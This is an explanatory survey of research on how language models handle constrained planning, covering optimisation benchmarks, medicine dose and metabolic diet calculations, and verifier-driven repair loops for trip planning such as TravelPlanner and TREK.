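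Even so, facility location had the highest feasibility of the ten areas, probably because the test problems had more slack than this example. Opening an extra site makes the capacity and distance limits easier to meet, so a planner can often get a feasible answer by spending more than necessary. The models' results fit this explanation. Their most common violation in this area was opening slightly too many sites and exceeding the budget, and their feasible plans typically cost 9% more than the optimum. The best of the 102 feasible plans was still 0.8% above it.

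Crew assignment has no such easy way to meet the constraints. Every task needs enough hours from qualified workers, and the workloads must stay balanced. Adding hours to cover a task can unbalance the workloads, and moving those hours to a colleague only helps if the colleague is qualified. Only one of the 120 answers was feasible.

Tso and colleagues describe crew assignment as having fractional hours, linear constraints and a linear cost. That description makes it a linear program, like Stigler's diet problem, and linear programs are usually the easiest problems for a solver. So problems that are hard for a language model are not always hard for a solver.

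The ten areas don't provide a controlled test of interaction, because the researchers didn't try to make them equally difficult. *LexiCon*, a planning benchmark, comes closer because it takes existing tasks and adds constraints on what must happen when. GPT-5, o3 and R1 all did worse as the tasks became more constrained.

### What went wrong in the answers

Tso and colleagues counted 4,314 violations, 64% of them in project planning and crew assignment. That percentage overstates their share of the problem, because one misunderstanding can break a constraint for every task in a plan. The two areas account for 41% of the infeasible answers.

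In project planning, nearly every answer gave tasks less time than they required. The researchers conclude that the models misunderstood how the durations worked. But six models from three companies all made this mistake on nearly every problem, so the wording or the answer format may be partly to blame. For example, if a task takes three periods and starts in period 4, someone who counts both the first and the last period will write that it finishes in period 6. A checker that subtracts the start from the finish gets two periods and rejects the plan. This explanation is only a guess, and Gurobi's proof can't confirm it or rule it out, because the proof applies to the formal version of each problem and not to the text that the models read.

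In bin packing, most violations were references to bins that didn't exist, such as "b2-1", which Tso and colleagues call hallucination. The name looks like a label for the first copy of bin b2, so the models may have packed sensibly but named the bins wrongly, though a warehouse system would still reject the answer.

Other answers showed a better grasp of the problem but broke one kind of rule. Delivery routes missed customers' time windows, portfolios held too little in defensive assets, and work schedules left too little rest between shifts. Failures were mildest in order fulfilment, where the 25 infeasible answers had 26 violations in total.

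Arithmetic seems to have been a smaller problem. The models also reported the objective value of their own plans, and 12.5% of these figures were wrong, some by a wide margin. GPT-5.2-pro once reported 2.3 times the true value of a correct assignment, and Gemini sometimes gave a return of 0.1057 as 105.7. Still, the reported values were right much more often than the calorie totals that chatbots print under meal plans. The models were given every number and had plenty of room to work through the sums, so most of the infeasible plans probably came from misreading the problem or choosing badly.

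### How success changes with problem size

Each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible plans and makes the answer longer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In a 2026 benchmark, Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested models on many kinds of combinatorial problems, where the task is to pick the best of a huge number of combinations. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports that the models answered directly, and that both feasibility and quality fell as the problems became larger and more complex.

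Size affects some types of problem much more than others, though. In *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 57% of easy problems, 23% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones in one type of project scheduling. On job shop problems, its feasibility rate stayed between 96% and 100%.

Despite the low scores in project scheduling, a feasible schedule is easy to construct, because a manager can always do the activities one at a time in an allowed order. That schedule is slow, but it never needs more workers or machines than are available. GPT-5.5 presumably failed because it was trying to finish the project sooner, as the task required. Someone who needs a workable schedule more than a fast one might get a better result by saying so in the prompt.

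*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated combinatorial puzzles at two levels of difficulty. The average score of the leading models fell from 80.5% on the easier set to 42.0% on the harder one. Part of that drop comes from how the puzzles were selected, since the harder set includes only puzzles that at least one leading model had failed.

About 31% of the harder puzzles have no solution, and the correct answer is to say so. *ConstraintBench* doesn't test this, although people often ask for plans that can't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized only 17% of the impossible puzzles. Its overall score was 18.5%, lower than the about 31% it would have scored by answering "impossible" every time.

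### Writing order and newer models

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* that language models struggle with such problems partly because a plan written from left to right is hard to revise. They compared ordinary models with a *diffusion* language model, which starts with a blank answer, fills in positions in any order and can erase them. Their 8-billion-parameter version found optimal schedules for 80.2% of the job shop problems, more than GPT-5.4 did even with extensive reasoning. However, it had trained on 30,000 examples of the task, so its lead over GPT-5.4 isn't good evidence about writing order. The researchers also report a fairer comparison, in which it clearly beat ordinary models of its own size. For example, it solved 90.4% of a set of hard logic puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 36.6% even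 with a verifier guiding its revisions.

All the models tested in *ConstraintBench* date from early 2026 or before, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026 and is also no longer current, gave feasible answers to 55.9% of the *SCHEDBench* problems and solved 66.9% of the harder *MathConstraint* puzzles without tools. These figures are not comparable with GPT-5.2-pro's 65.0% because the problems are different.

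In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.4% of problems from families with no known method that is fast on every large case, and 94.4% of problems from easier families. The test has time limits, which suggests that it scores programs the models write rather than plans they write directly. If so, the gap between hard and easy problems remains even when a model can use code.

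### What changes when the model can run code

A score without tools measures how well a chatbot does using only its own reasoning, but many current systems can also write a program, run it and check the result. Pati and colleagues tested the same models on the same puzzles with and without tools. With tools, each model could run Python up to eight times and use general-purpose solvers.

| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
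|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |

The models' scores without tools were a poor guide to their scores with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored less than half as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro without tools but was far ahead with them. Sonnet ran without extended reasoning, so code may have done work that other models had already done by thinking longer. Cutting the limit on attempts from eight rounds to four lowered some scores by as much as 37 percentage points. The problems are abstract puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and the gains could be different for staff schedules or budgets.

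In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) used Claude models released between June and September 2026 as coding agents, which write programs, run them and revise them for hours. The agents could use free tools but no commercial solver. In some runs they worked alone, and in others the researchers gave them goals, feedback and papers but wrote none of the solver code.

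One of the problems had 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, for a total of 100,000 operations. The best published schedule took 533,080 time units. An agent's program found one that took 525,515, within about 0.6% of a proven lower limit. The researchers then ran the program on all ten problems of that family, giving it the same computer and time limit as two commercial solvers. Its schedules were at most 1.8% above the lower limit, while those from the commercial solvers were 2.4% to 5.8% above. A commercial solver did better on one set of problems involving transport robots.

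A direct answer to the largest of these problems would list 100,000 start times, which wouldn't fit within the 64,000 tokens that *ConstraintBench* allowed. Tso and colleagues don't recommend direct answers for real business planning. They consider their test relevant when no solver is available, an answer is needed quickly, or a rough plan gives a solver a starting point.

Having the model write code wouldn't fix every failure in the test. If the model gets the task durations wrong, it will probably write the same mistake into the program.

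## Medicine doses and medical diets with strict limits

Calculating a medicine dose takes far less arithmetic than planning a week of meals. Most of the possible mistakes come before the arithmetic, in choosing the rule, the units and the facts about the patient.

### How limits determine a dose

Take an invented syrup for children that contains 20 mg of medicine per mL. The rule is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, with at most 400 mg in one dose and at most 1,200 mg in 24 hours. The dose is the smallest of these amounts:

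- 10 mg × the child's weight in kg
- 400 mg
- 1,200 mg − the amount taken in the past 24 hours

Dividing the dose in mg by 20 gives the volume in mL. An 18 kg child who has taken no doses so far gets 180 mg, or 9 mL. For a 45 kg child, the weight rule gives 450 mg, which is over the single-dose maximum, so the dose is 400 mg, or 20 mL. After three 400 mg doses in 24 hours, the child has reached the daily maximum, and the right answer is no dose.

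A language model can easily do these sums. But if a parent writes that a child weighs 40, meaning pounds (18 kg), a model that assumes kilograms will calculate 400 mg, more than twice the right dose. Checking the dose against either maximum would not reveal the error. Confusing mg with mL is worse, because 180 mL of the syrup contains 3,600 mg. If the child has also had a cold remedy with the same ingredient, the daily total will be wrong unless someone tells the model about the remedy.

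People also make these mistakes without AI. PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Acetaminophen* reproduces the boxed warning on the US label for injected acetaminophen (paracetamol). The warning lists four errors: confusing mg with mL, ignoring the weight of patients under 50 kg, programming the infusion pump wrongly, and exceeding the daily maximum from all sources.

Chatbots get some limits wrong even when no arithmetic is needed. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared ChatGPT's and Gemini's advice on how long to stop blood thinners before regional anaesthesia with a 2025 guideline. ChatGPT's advice matched the guideline 64% of the time and Gemini's 62%. ChatGPT gave too short a wait in 20% of its answers and Gemini in 12%, so a needle could be inserted near the spine while the drug is still working. Gemini also gave too long a wait in 22% of its answers, while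 ChatGPT never did.

### Asking whether to take another dose

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han et al., 2026) tested whether models apply the limits printed on ordinary painkillers. Its benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions about adult use of acetaminophen and ibuprofen, 145 of them from Reddit. Two annotators used US product labels to decide whether each proposed dose was allowed (74 questions), prohibited (114) or impossible to judge (42), usually because a fact was missing.

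Medicine labels can set several limits at once. The Tylenol Extra Strength label, for example, allows an adult 1,000 mg every six hours but no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours. The 3,000 mg limit applies to any 24-hour period, so the total doesn't reset at midnight.

Eight models answered every question five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its final answer. Consistency is the average share of a model's five runs that gave that answer.

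| Model | Correct | Prohibited doses approved | Unclear cases recognized | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 82.9% |
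| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 80.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 85.1% |

Answering "no" every time would score 49.6%. The models' accuracy is fairly similar, but their false approval rates range from 14.0% to 60.5%. In one false approval, a user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10. It based the approval on the daily total of 4,000 mg and didn't check the single dose, which was twice the limit.

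Asking the same question again wouldn't help much, since all eight models were far more consistent than accurate. GPT-5.6-terra gave the same answer about 94% of the time but was right on only 55% of the questions. It rarely approved prohibited doses, but it rejected only 48% of them and presumably called most of the rest unclear. That is safer than approving them, but it doesn't tell the person asking that the dose is prohibited.

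These figures probably understate what current chatbots can do. Five of the models are small or mid-sized open models from 2025 or earlier, and both GPT-5 models ran with reasoning turned off and could give only short answers.

Some false approvals may also come from applying a different rule rather than carelessness. A widely known general limit for acetaminophen is 4,000 mg a day, but the Extra Strength label sets the limit at 3,000 mg. Kousar and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding the label facts to the prompt. Accuracy rose for all eight models, but false approvals fell for only three and rose for three others. Six models also became worse at noticing missing information, perhaps because having the rule made the question look answerable.

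Adding a checklist to the prompt, with instructions to check strength, timing, earlier doses and missing facts, had the opposite effect: all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses. GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but it now labeled nearly everything unclear and was right on only 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite answer.

### Remembering a formula and applying it

Most dose decisions in hospitals also depend on formulas. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests models on 55 clinical calculators, which are published formulas and scoring systems for measures such as kidney function or stroke risk. The model has to find the relevant facts in a patient's notes and calculate the result. For most formulas, an answer within 5% counts as correct, but a points score must match exactly.

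Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the code that produces the benchmark's answers. One calculator gave patients no points for liver disease because of the misspelling "liver_diease". Another converts opioid doses to the equivalent amount of morphine, and for fentanyl patches it used a factor of 0.13 instead of the 2.4 in current US guidance. This understated the dose about 18-fold, so the benchmark could mark a model wrong for using the right factor.

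Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the models the formula along with the notes. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, went from 51.9% correct to 81.5%, and adding step-by-step instructions raised that by only half a point. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to remembering formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 to finding the facts. The last two estimates are rough because they depend on how many of the remaining errors GPT-5.2-Thinking could fix, and that model both reads notes better and has tools for arithmetic.

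*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) separated the steps more cleanly by giving two older open models different amounts of help on a corrected version of the benchmark.

| What the model gets | What it does | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient facts | Recalls the formula, does the sums | 29.2% | 49.8% |
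| Patient facts and formula | Does the sums | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Patient facts and formula | Writes a program to do the sums | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Notes only | Finds the facts, recalls the formula, writes a program | 28.0% | 44.7% |

Supplying the formula raised the smaller model's score by 43 points and the larger model's by 34. Having a program do the arithmetic added only 3 and 7 points, and the 3-point gain could be due to chance. The last row is the closest to a chatbot with only a code interpreter. If such a chatbot produces the wrong formula, its answer will be wrong even though the interpreter does the arithmetic correctly.

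A model can recall the correct formula and still get the answer wrong. After training on worked examples, a small model in *MEDCALC-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) produced a correct formula for 53.9% of questions but a correct answer for only 40.7%. Further training with rewards for correct formulas and accurate answers raised formula accuracy by 4 percentage points and answer accuracy by almost 11, to 51.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from better use of formulas the model could already recall.

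Their models did best on dosage questions, answering 87.5% to 90% correctly, compared with 57.5% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But the test had only 40 of these questions, from two calculators, and the training data also covered two dosage calculators, probably the same ones. Training also used the original benchmark, so the models may have learned some of the errors in its code.

A model can use the wrong patient data in a calculation. In one case from the audit, a man's creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic and 2.0 mg/dL six days later in the emergency department. The question called for the later value, but GLM-4.7 used the earlier one. Because the formula divides by creatinine, this doubled the estimate of his kidney function, from about 30 to 61 mL per minute. Doctors lower the doses of many drugs when kidney function is poor,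 so this error could hide the need for a lower dose.

### Diets that work like doses

Some children have to eat protein in measured amounts because they can't break down certain amino acids, the building blocks of protein. These are phenylalanine in phenylketonuria (PKU), leucine, isoleucine and valine in maple syrup urine disease (MSUD), and isoleucine, valine, methionine and threonine in propionic acidemia. The usual diet limits natural protein and adds a medical formula without those amino acids. Guidelines set most of the amounts as ranges because too little is also dangerous.

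*Exploratory benchmarking of AI-generated diet plans for inherited protein metabolism disorders* (Ülger and Adıgüzel, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on a hypothetical 5-year-old boy weighing 18.3 kg. Each model was asked for a three-day menu for each disorder, and the study compared the menus' daily averages with specialist guidelines. The prompts named the disorder but none of the limits, so the models had to recall the limits as well as meet them.

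| Disorder | Daily amount | Guideline | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | Phenylalanine | 200–1,100 mg | Within range | Within range |
| PKU | Tyrosine | 4,000–6,000 mg | 3,932 mg | 863 mg |
| PKU | Protein, % of standard intake | 120–140% | 243% | 90% |
| MSUD | Leucine | 275–500 mg | Within range | Within range |
| MSUD | Energy, % of standard intake | About 100% | 110% | 63% |
| Propionic acidemia | Natural protein per kg | 0.57–0.95 g | 0.53 g | 0.44 g |
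| Propionic acidemia | Total protein per kg | 0.95–1.14 g | 2.15 g | 2.50 g |

Both models kept the best-known danger in each of the first two disorders within its range, and missed other limits that matter too.

The two PKU menus differ 3.5-fold in leucine, with 4,574 mg a day from ChatGPT and 1,319 mg from Gemini, but leucine isn't what a PKU diet has to control. Both menus for MSUD, where leucine does have to be controlled, kept it in range. The PKU menus differ even more in tyrosine, which matters because children with PKU can't properly make it from phenylalanine, as the body normally does, and need to get it from their diet.

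ChatGPT's menu is less than 2% short on tyrosine, which is well within the uncertainty of food data. Protein is the bigger problem, because the menu has 46 g a day and the guideline allows at most about 27 g. Cutting every portion to meet that limit would also reduce tyrosine to around 2,300 mg. Meeting both limits requires at least 150 mg of tyrosine per gram of protein, but ChatGPT's menu has 85 mg and Gemini's has 50 mg.

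It is unclear whether any ordinary menu could reach 150. The tyrosine range is the same for all children over four, but the protein allowance is lower for smaller children. A dietitian's menu would have shown whether the targets are compatible, but Ülger and Adıgüzel didn't include one.

Gemini's MSUD menu provided only 958 kcal a day, which can defeat the purpose of limiting leucine. A child who gets too little energy breaks down muscle protein, and this releases leucine into the blood even when the food contains little of it. The menu's isoleucine and valine were also below their ranges. In propionic acidemia, both menus had too little natural protein but about twice the maximum total protein, so most of the protein must have come from formula.

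None of the six menus met all the limits for its disorder, and a parent would have had no easy way to tell. The study had only one menu per model for each disorder, so it can't show which model is better or how often either would make these mistakes.

### Calculators with checked rules

A solver is useful for choosing among many plans that meet the constraints. Dosing involves very little choice, because the rule and the patient's facts determine either a single dose or that no dose is permitted. An optimizer would need an objective that nobody asked for, and if someone entered the daily maximum as a soft target, it could exceed the maximum to get closer to another target. An ordinary calculator program just applies the rule. A pharmacist can compare it line by line with the label and test it on cases with known answers, including ones right at the limits.

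For a metabolic diet, fixed rules can set the limits for a child of a given age and weight and recompute the plan's totals, but choosing foods that fit those limits still requires a search.

Calculators written for specific tasks have reduced language models' errors in tests. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Goodell and colleagues in which these calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based system and from 88% to 16% for a Llama-based one. A general code interpreter helped less.

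Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found something similar with 22 hand-written calculators. Given the right facts, the calculators were correct on all 440 questions they covered. When the two Qwen models had to find the facts in the notes, the results were still right about 97% of the time. When the same models wrote their own programs from memory, they got 40% and 58% of those questions right. But none of the calculators computes a points-based score, and such scores often depend on facts that have to be inferred from the notes.

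The library gave no answer to the other 660 questions, so its overall score was 40%. For dosing, no answer is much better than a wrong one, but a tool that leaves most questions unanswered won't get much use. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified calculator where one exists, using a program written by the model where none does, and giving no answer where neither is trustworthy.

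Models can also write the calculators in advance, which costs less than having people do it. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for all 55 calculators, wrote a program for each and corrected it against eight solved examples. A small model then extracted the facts from each patient's notes. The system got 86.7% of answers right, compared with 69.5% when the small model answered directly.

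Of its 146 wrong answers, 66 came from the programs or their output. One program, which converts doses between steroids, checked the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated it as cortisone, a weaker drug, and gave an equivalent dexamethasone dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The eight examples hadn't exposed the bug. A program like this repeats its mistake for every such patient, but one correction fixes it for all of them.

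Someone has to keep checking the rules, because they can contain errors and go out of date. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues flagged 16 of the benchmark's 55 formulas for concerns about their version, use or coefficients, and guidelines have already replaced four of them. They also found that 28 of the 55 formula texts they had prepared for their own models were wrong or incomplete, and corrected them.

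### What the language model still has to do

Ordinary questions have to be turned into inputs before a rule checker can use them, and simple software does this badly. Kousar and colleagues wrote a rule checker that searched their 230 questions for drug names, amounts and times. It could process only 38 of them and got 13 right, mostly because people describe timing in so many ways. They didn't try having a language model extract the facts for the checker, which is the obvious next test.

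The model may also have to choose which calculator to use. In Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, o1 chose the right one for 66% of questions, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. About half of the best models' errors came from misunderstanding the case, and only 7% came from not knowing the calculators. Newer models may well do better.

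The other 80 errors in Zhong and colleagues' system came from extraction. One patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and the model failed to infer that he had high cholesterol, so his heart-risk score was calculated as 4 instead of 5.

Missing facts are more dangerous for doses. A calculator can require the time and amount of every earlier dose, so the model has to ask for them. This protection fails if the model fills in a missing value itself. Zhong and colleagues told their extraction model to record a yes-or-no risk factor as "no" when it wasn't mentioned, which is reasonable for scoring a detailed hospital record. But someone asking about taking another tablet may not have mentioned the last one. If the model enters that dose as "none", the calculator can approve a new dose that breaks the limit.

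## Checking a draft and sending it back, with trip budgets as the test

In a draft-and-repair loop, the model revises its plan after each report from the verifier, until a version passes or the loop reaches its round limit. Researchers often test the method on trip planning, because a trip has to satisfy many rules at once and a program can check most of them.

### How a repair can break something else

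Suppose a couple use a loop like this to plan a three-night trip. They have a budget of $1,000 and already hold concert tickets for 7 p.m. on the first day.

| Version | Flights | Hotel | Food and tickets | Total | Failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning, $420 | A, $450 | $230 | $1,100 | $100 over budget |
| 2 | Evening, $300 | A, $450 | $230 | $980 | Lands after the concert starts |
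| 3 | Morning, $420 | B, $330 | $230 | $980 | Hotel B requires four nights |
| 4 | Morning, $420 | C, $345 | $230 | $995 | None |

A verifier that checked only the budget would have accepted the second version, and the couple would have missed the concert. The loop can also return to earlier versions. A model that sees only the latest complaint, about the late flight, might go back to the first one. Keeping every version and report in the conversation makes this less likely.

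It helps if the report gives details, such as "over budget by $100" instead of just "failed", because the model can then use the size of the overrun to revise the plan. *FormalRx* (2026) compares the two kinds of feedback on 100 problems in translating mathematics into a formal language, and counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right. The first drafts solved 42. After three rounds of repair, the total was 49 with detailed error reports and 44 with verdicts alone, a small difference in the expected direction.

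The verifier should be a program wherever possible, because a model that reviews a plan can make the same mistakes as a model that writes one. In *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026), a small model, Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B, judged the results of database queries about road crashes. It accepted 225 of 242 correct results, but also 33 of 55 wrong ones, and a wrong result that the judge accepts is never sent back for repair. The judge did worse with a checklist, accepting 93% of the wrong results. A stronger model would probably do better, but adding up fares requires no judgement, so a program can do it.

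The program also needs its own price data, because adding up the prices in the plan would catch a wrong sum but not an invented fare.

### Dividing a power budget

Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, tested the loop on problems that can grow to any size. In the main problem, a transmitter must divide a fixed amount of power among *K* radio channels to get the highest total data rate. A channel with noise level *f* and power *x* carries data at a rate of log₂(1 + *x*/*f*), so each extra unit of power adds less than the one before.

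The best way to divide power among the channels, called water-filling, gives each channel the difference between a common level and its noise, or nothing if its noise is above that level. The common level is the one that makes the powers add up to the budget. With noise levels of 1, 2 and 6 and five units of power, the common level is 4, and the channels get 3, 2 and 0.

Guo and Bereyhi gave OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview 30 random problems at each size. A program sorted the bad answers into format errors (such as a list of the wrong length), broken constraints, and valid but suboptimal answers. The model got a different message for each kind of error. If an answer was over budget, for example, the message gave its total and the limit.

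With a single attempt, o4-mini gave valid answers about half the time at 90 channels. With up to five attempts and feedback, it gave valid answers more than half the time up to 130 channels. Gemini stayed above half up to 170 channels with one attempt, and above 90% at 200 channels with up to five.

Trying again may alone explain much of this improvement. Gemini's single answers were still valid more than a third of the time at 400 channels, so they were presumably valid at least that often at 200. If each attempt independently has a one-in-three chance of being valid, five attempts without feedback will produce at least one valid answer 87% of the time. Guo and Bereyhi didn't compare the loop with five fresh attempts, so their results show that a loop extends the range, but not how much of the improvement comes from the feedback messages.

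Many of the invalid answers were close to valid. In one problem with 150 channels and a budget of 60 units, o4-mini used 60.45. The nonzero powers that Guo and Bereyhi print from that answer are all about 0.0045 too high, as if the model had used the right method but set the common level slightly wrong. A line of code could repair this by reducing every power by about 0.7%. The same repair wouldn't work for a trip that is over budget, because a traveler can't book part of a flight.

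On larger problems, the most common error was a list with too many or too few numbers. Optimizing the data rate per unit of power used is a harder calculation, and o4-mini found the optimum in only about 3% of single attempts with 40 channels.

The last problem was to find the point closest to a given point, subject to an equation, an upper limit and a ban on negative values. Only Gemini took this test, always with up to five attempts. When the equation had to hold to within 0.001, its share of valid answers fell from 93% with 30 variables to 13% with 60. Most of the valid answers were also optimal, so Gemini's difficulty was in satisfying the equation precisely.

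The loop also relied on a conventional solver to decide when an answer was good enough to stop. The model never saw the solver's answer, but anyone who has such a solver can get the best allocation from it directly, usually within milliseconds.

### From 0.6% to over 90% on TravelPlanner

The 2024 benchmark *TravelPlanner* has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) describes its validation set of 180 requests and test set of 1,000. Of the benchmark's 13 constraints, five are hard constraints from the request: budget, cuisine, transport, room type and house rules such as allowing pets. The other eight are "commonsense" rules that the user doesn't state, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice and respecting a hotel's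 minimum stay.

A plan passes only if it meets every constraint that applies. Qi, Zhang and colleagues report in *TREK* (2026) that a GPT-4 Turbo agent, which had to look up the data before planning, passed 0.6% of the time. Under this all-or-nothing rule, pass rates can be low even when most individual checks pass. In one set of GPT-4o plans, Nimasha and colleagues found that 88.9% of the individual commonsense checks passed, but only 35% of the plans passed all eight, compared with the 39% expected if failures were independent.

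Nimasha and colleagues added a refiner to GPT-4o. A program scores each finished plan on budget, use of time, route, variety and other constraints, and the refiner then works on the weakest areas for up to five rounds. In one experiment, where the refiner repaired only the budget, the share of plans that met all the hard constraints rose from 50% to 60%, but the share of commonsense checks passed fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. When the refiner worked on every kind of constraint, the share of commonsense checks passed rose to 91.9%, and the share of plans that passed everything rose from 20% to 45%.

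The paper doesn't give the sample size for this result. The 88.9% is 88.875% before rounding, which would be 711 of 800 checks and so fits 100 plans with eight checks each. But all the whole-plan pass rates are multiples of 5%, which would be more likely with 20 plans. The unrefined plans are supposed to be the same baseline in both experiments, yet they pass 25% of the time in the budget experiment and 20% in the other. The refiner probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

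The refiner uses the researchers' own checks, which overlap only partly with the benchmark's. A plan's budget score falls gradually as it overspends, reaching zero only at 30% over budget, and a plan needs only 60 points out of 100 in each area. The program could therefore accept a plan that is slightly too expensive, unless the overrun also counts as a broken constraint elsewhere in the scoring.

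Other systems use code to limit the model's choices before the plan is finished. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), the model states what should be true after its next step, takes the step and checks the result. On *TravelPlanner*, code first removes every option that would break the budget or another constraint, so the model chooses only among those that are acceptable so far. This resembles the constrained decoding in the caterer example and has the same weakness, because an acceptable early choice can leave too little money for later ones. Failures were concentrated on the hotel and the journey home, which fits that explanation.

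The system, SDP, passed 61.7% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. An agent that used the same model to alternate between reasoning and looking things up passed 7.2%, and one that also wrote itself lessons from its failures passed 12.8%. Much of SDP's advantage probably comes from the filter. Jeong and colleagues found that their model-based check mattered far less on *TravelPlanner* than on most of their other tests, and they attribute this to the filter.

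In *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026), one copy of a model divides the trip into days, and other copies plan the days at the same time. A shared ledger records the spending, and code rejects any purchase that would exceed the total budget or book the same place twice. If a copy can't plan its day within its share of the budget, it reports the shortfall, and the first copy divides the trip again. The ledger covers only a few of the rules. The model learned the rest in training, where its reward depended on satisfying the constraints.

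*TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2026) checks the plan at every stage. It first retrieves the relevant flights, hotels and other data, and removes duplicates and inconsistent entries. It then uses rules to set the order of cities and the days in each. Next, a model suggests transport, rooms, meals and activities, and a program checks them. Later choices may not break a constraint that earlier ones have satisfied. Finally, a model proposes improvements for up to eight rounds, and TriFlow accepts only changes that keep the plan feasible.

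This order prevents repairs from undoing one another, but it also makes early mistakes permanent. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to problems that TriFlow could fix only by reversing an earlier decision. TriFlow passed 96.7% of the easy requests but 80% of the hard ones. They don't report whether its checks copy those used by the benchmark.

They list only one system with a higher score, a 2024 design by Hao and colleagues that uses formal verification tools. The model translates the request into a formal problem, and a solver looks for a plan. A solver can enforce only the rules someone has written down for it, so this system must have had the benchmark's rules in some form. It averaged 246 seconds per request, compared with 23 for TriFlow.

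| System | Language model | What code does | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Not compared | Searches for the plan | 93.3%, validation set |
| TriFlow | GPT-4o | Builds an outline and checks each addition | 91.1%, validation set |
| SDP | GPT-4o | Removes options that break a constraint | 65.6% |
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B, with extra training | Rejects purchases that break the shared budget | 52.7%, test set |
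| Refiner | GPT-4o | Scores the finished plan | 45%, sample size not given |

Three of these systems used GPT-4o and their scores range from 45% to 91%, so the design around the model makes a large difference. Systems in which code restricts the choices early did better than the one that scores a finished plan, although nobody has compared them under the same conditions.

Scores on the validation set may also be too high for systems that researchers adjusted while testing on it. HiMAP-Travel did equally well on the validation and test sets. But ATLAS, in which several agents check and revise a plan, scored 44.4% in Jeong and colleagues' comparison, apparently on the validation set, and 35% on the test set, according to Bui and colleagues.

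The 91% pass rate also depends on knowing the rules in advance. The benchmark's eight commonsense rules are fixed, so a developer can write a check for each. A real traveller has their own rules, which may not come up until they see the plan.

### Tight and impossible budgets

*TREK* is a stricter test. Its 800 requests draw on a made-up but consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars, and a program scores every plan. About half of the 533 solvable requests have a budget only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest acceptable plan, and the rest have a budget 35% to 80% above it.

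Qi and colleagues tested 15 models as agents. The best, GPT-5.6, produced a fully acceptable plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median model did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 had the most trouble with needs that the traveller implies but doesn't state, which it fully met only 46.3% of the time. It passed every other type of check, including the budget check, at least 86.7% of the time. An example of an implied need is that a family with children requires nursing rooms or other facilities from a fixed list. The agent has to infer what is on the list, so part of the difficulty is guessing the benchmark's rules.

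The agents in *TREK* could look up prices and travel times but had no tool to check a whole plan before submitting it, so *TREK* measures drafting with good data rather than a repair loop. It still shows why a loop should enforce its checks instead of leaving them to the model. One free tool gave the exact minimum travel time used in scoring. Qwen3-Next-80B called it on 95.6% of requests, more than any other model, but still failed the travel-time check on 93.8% of the requests where that check applied.

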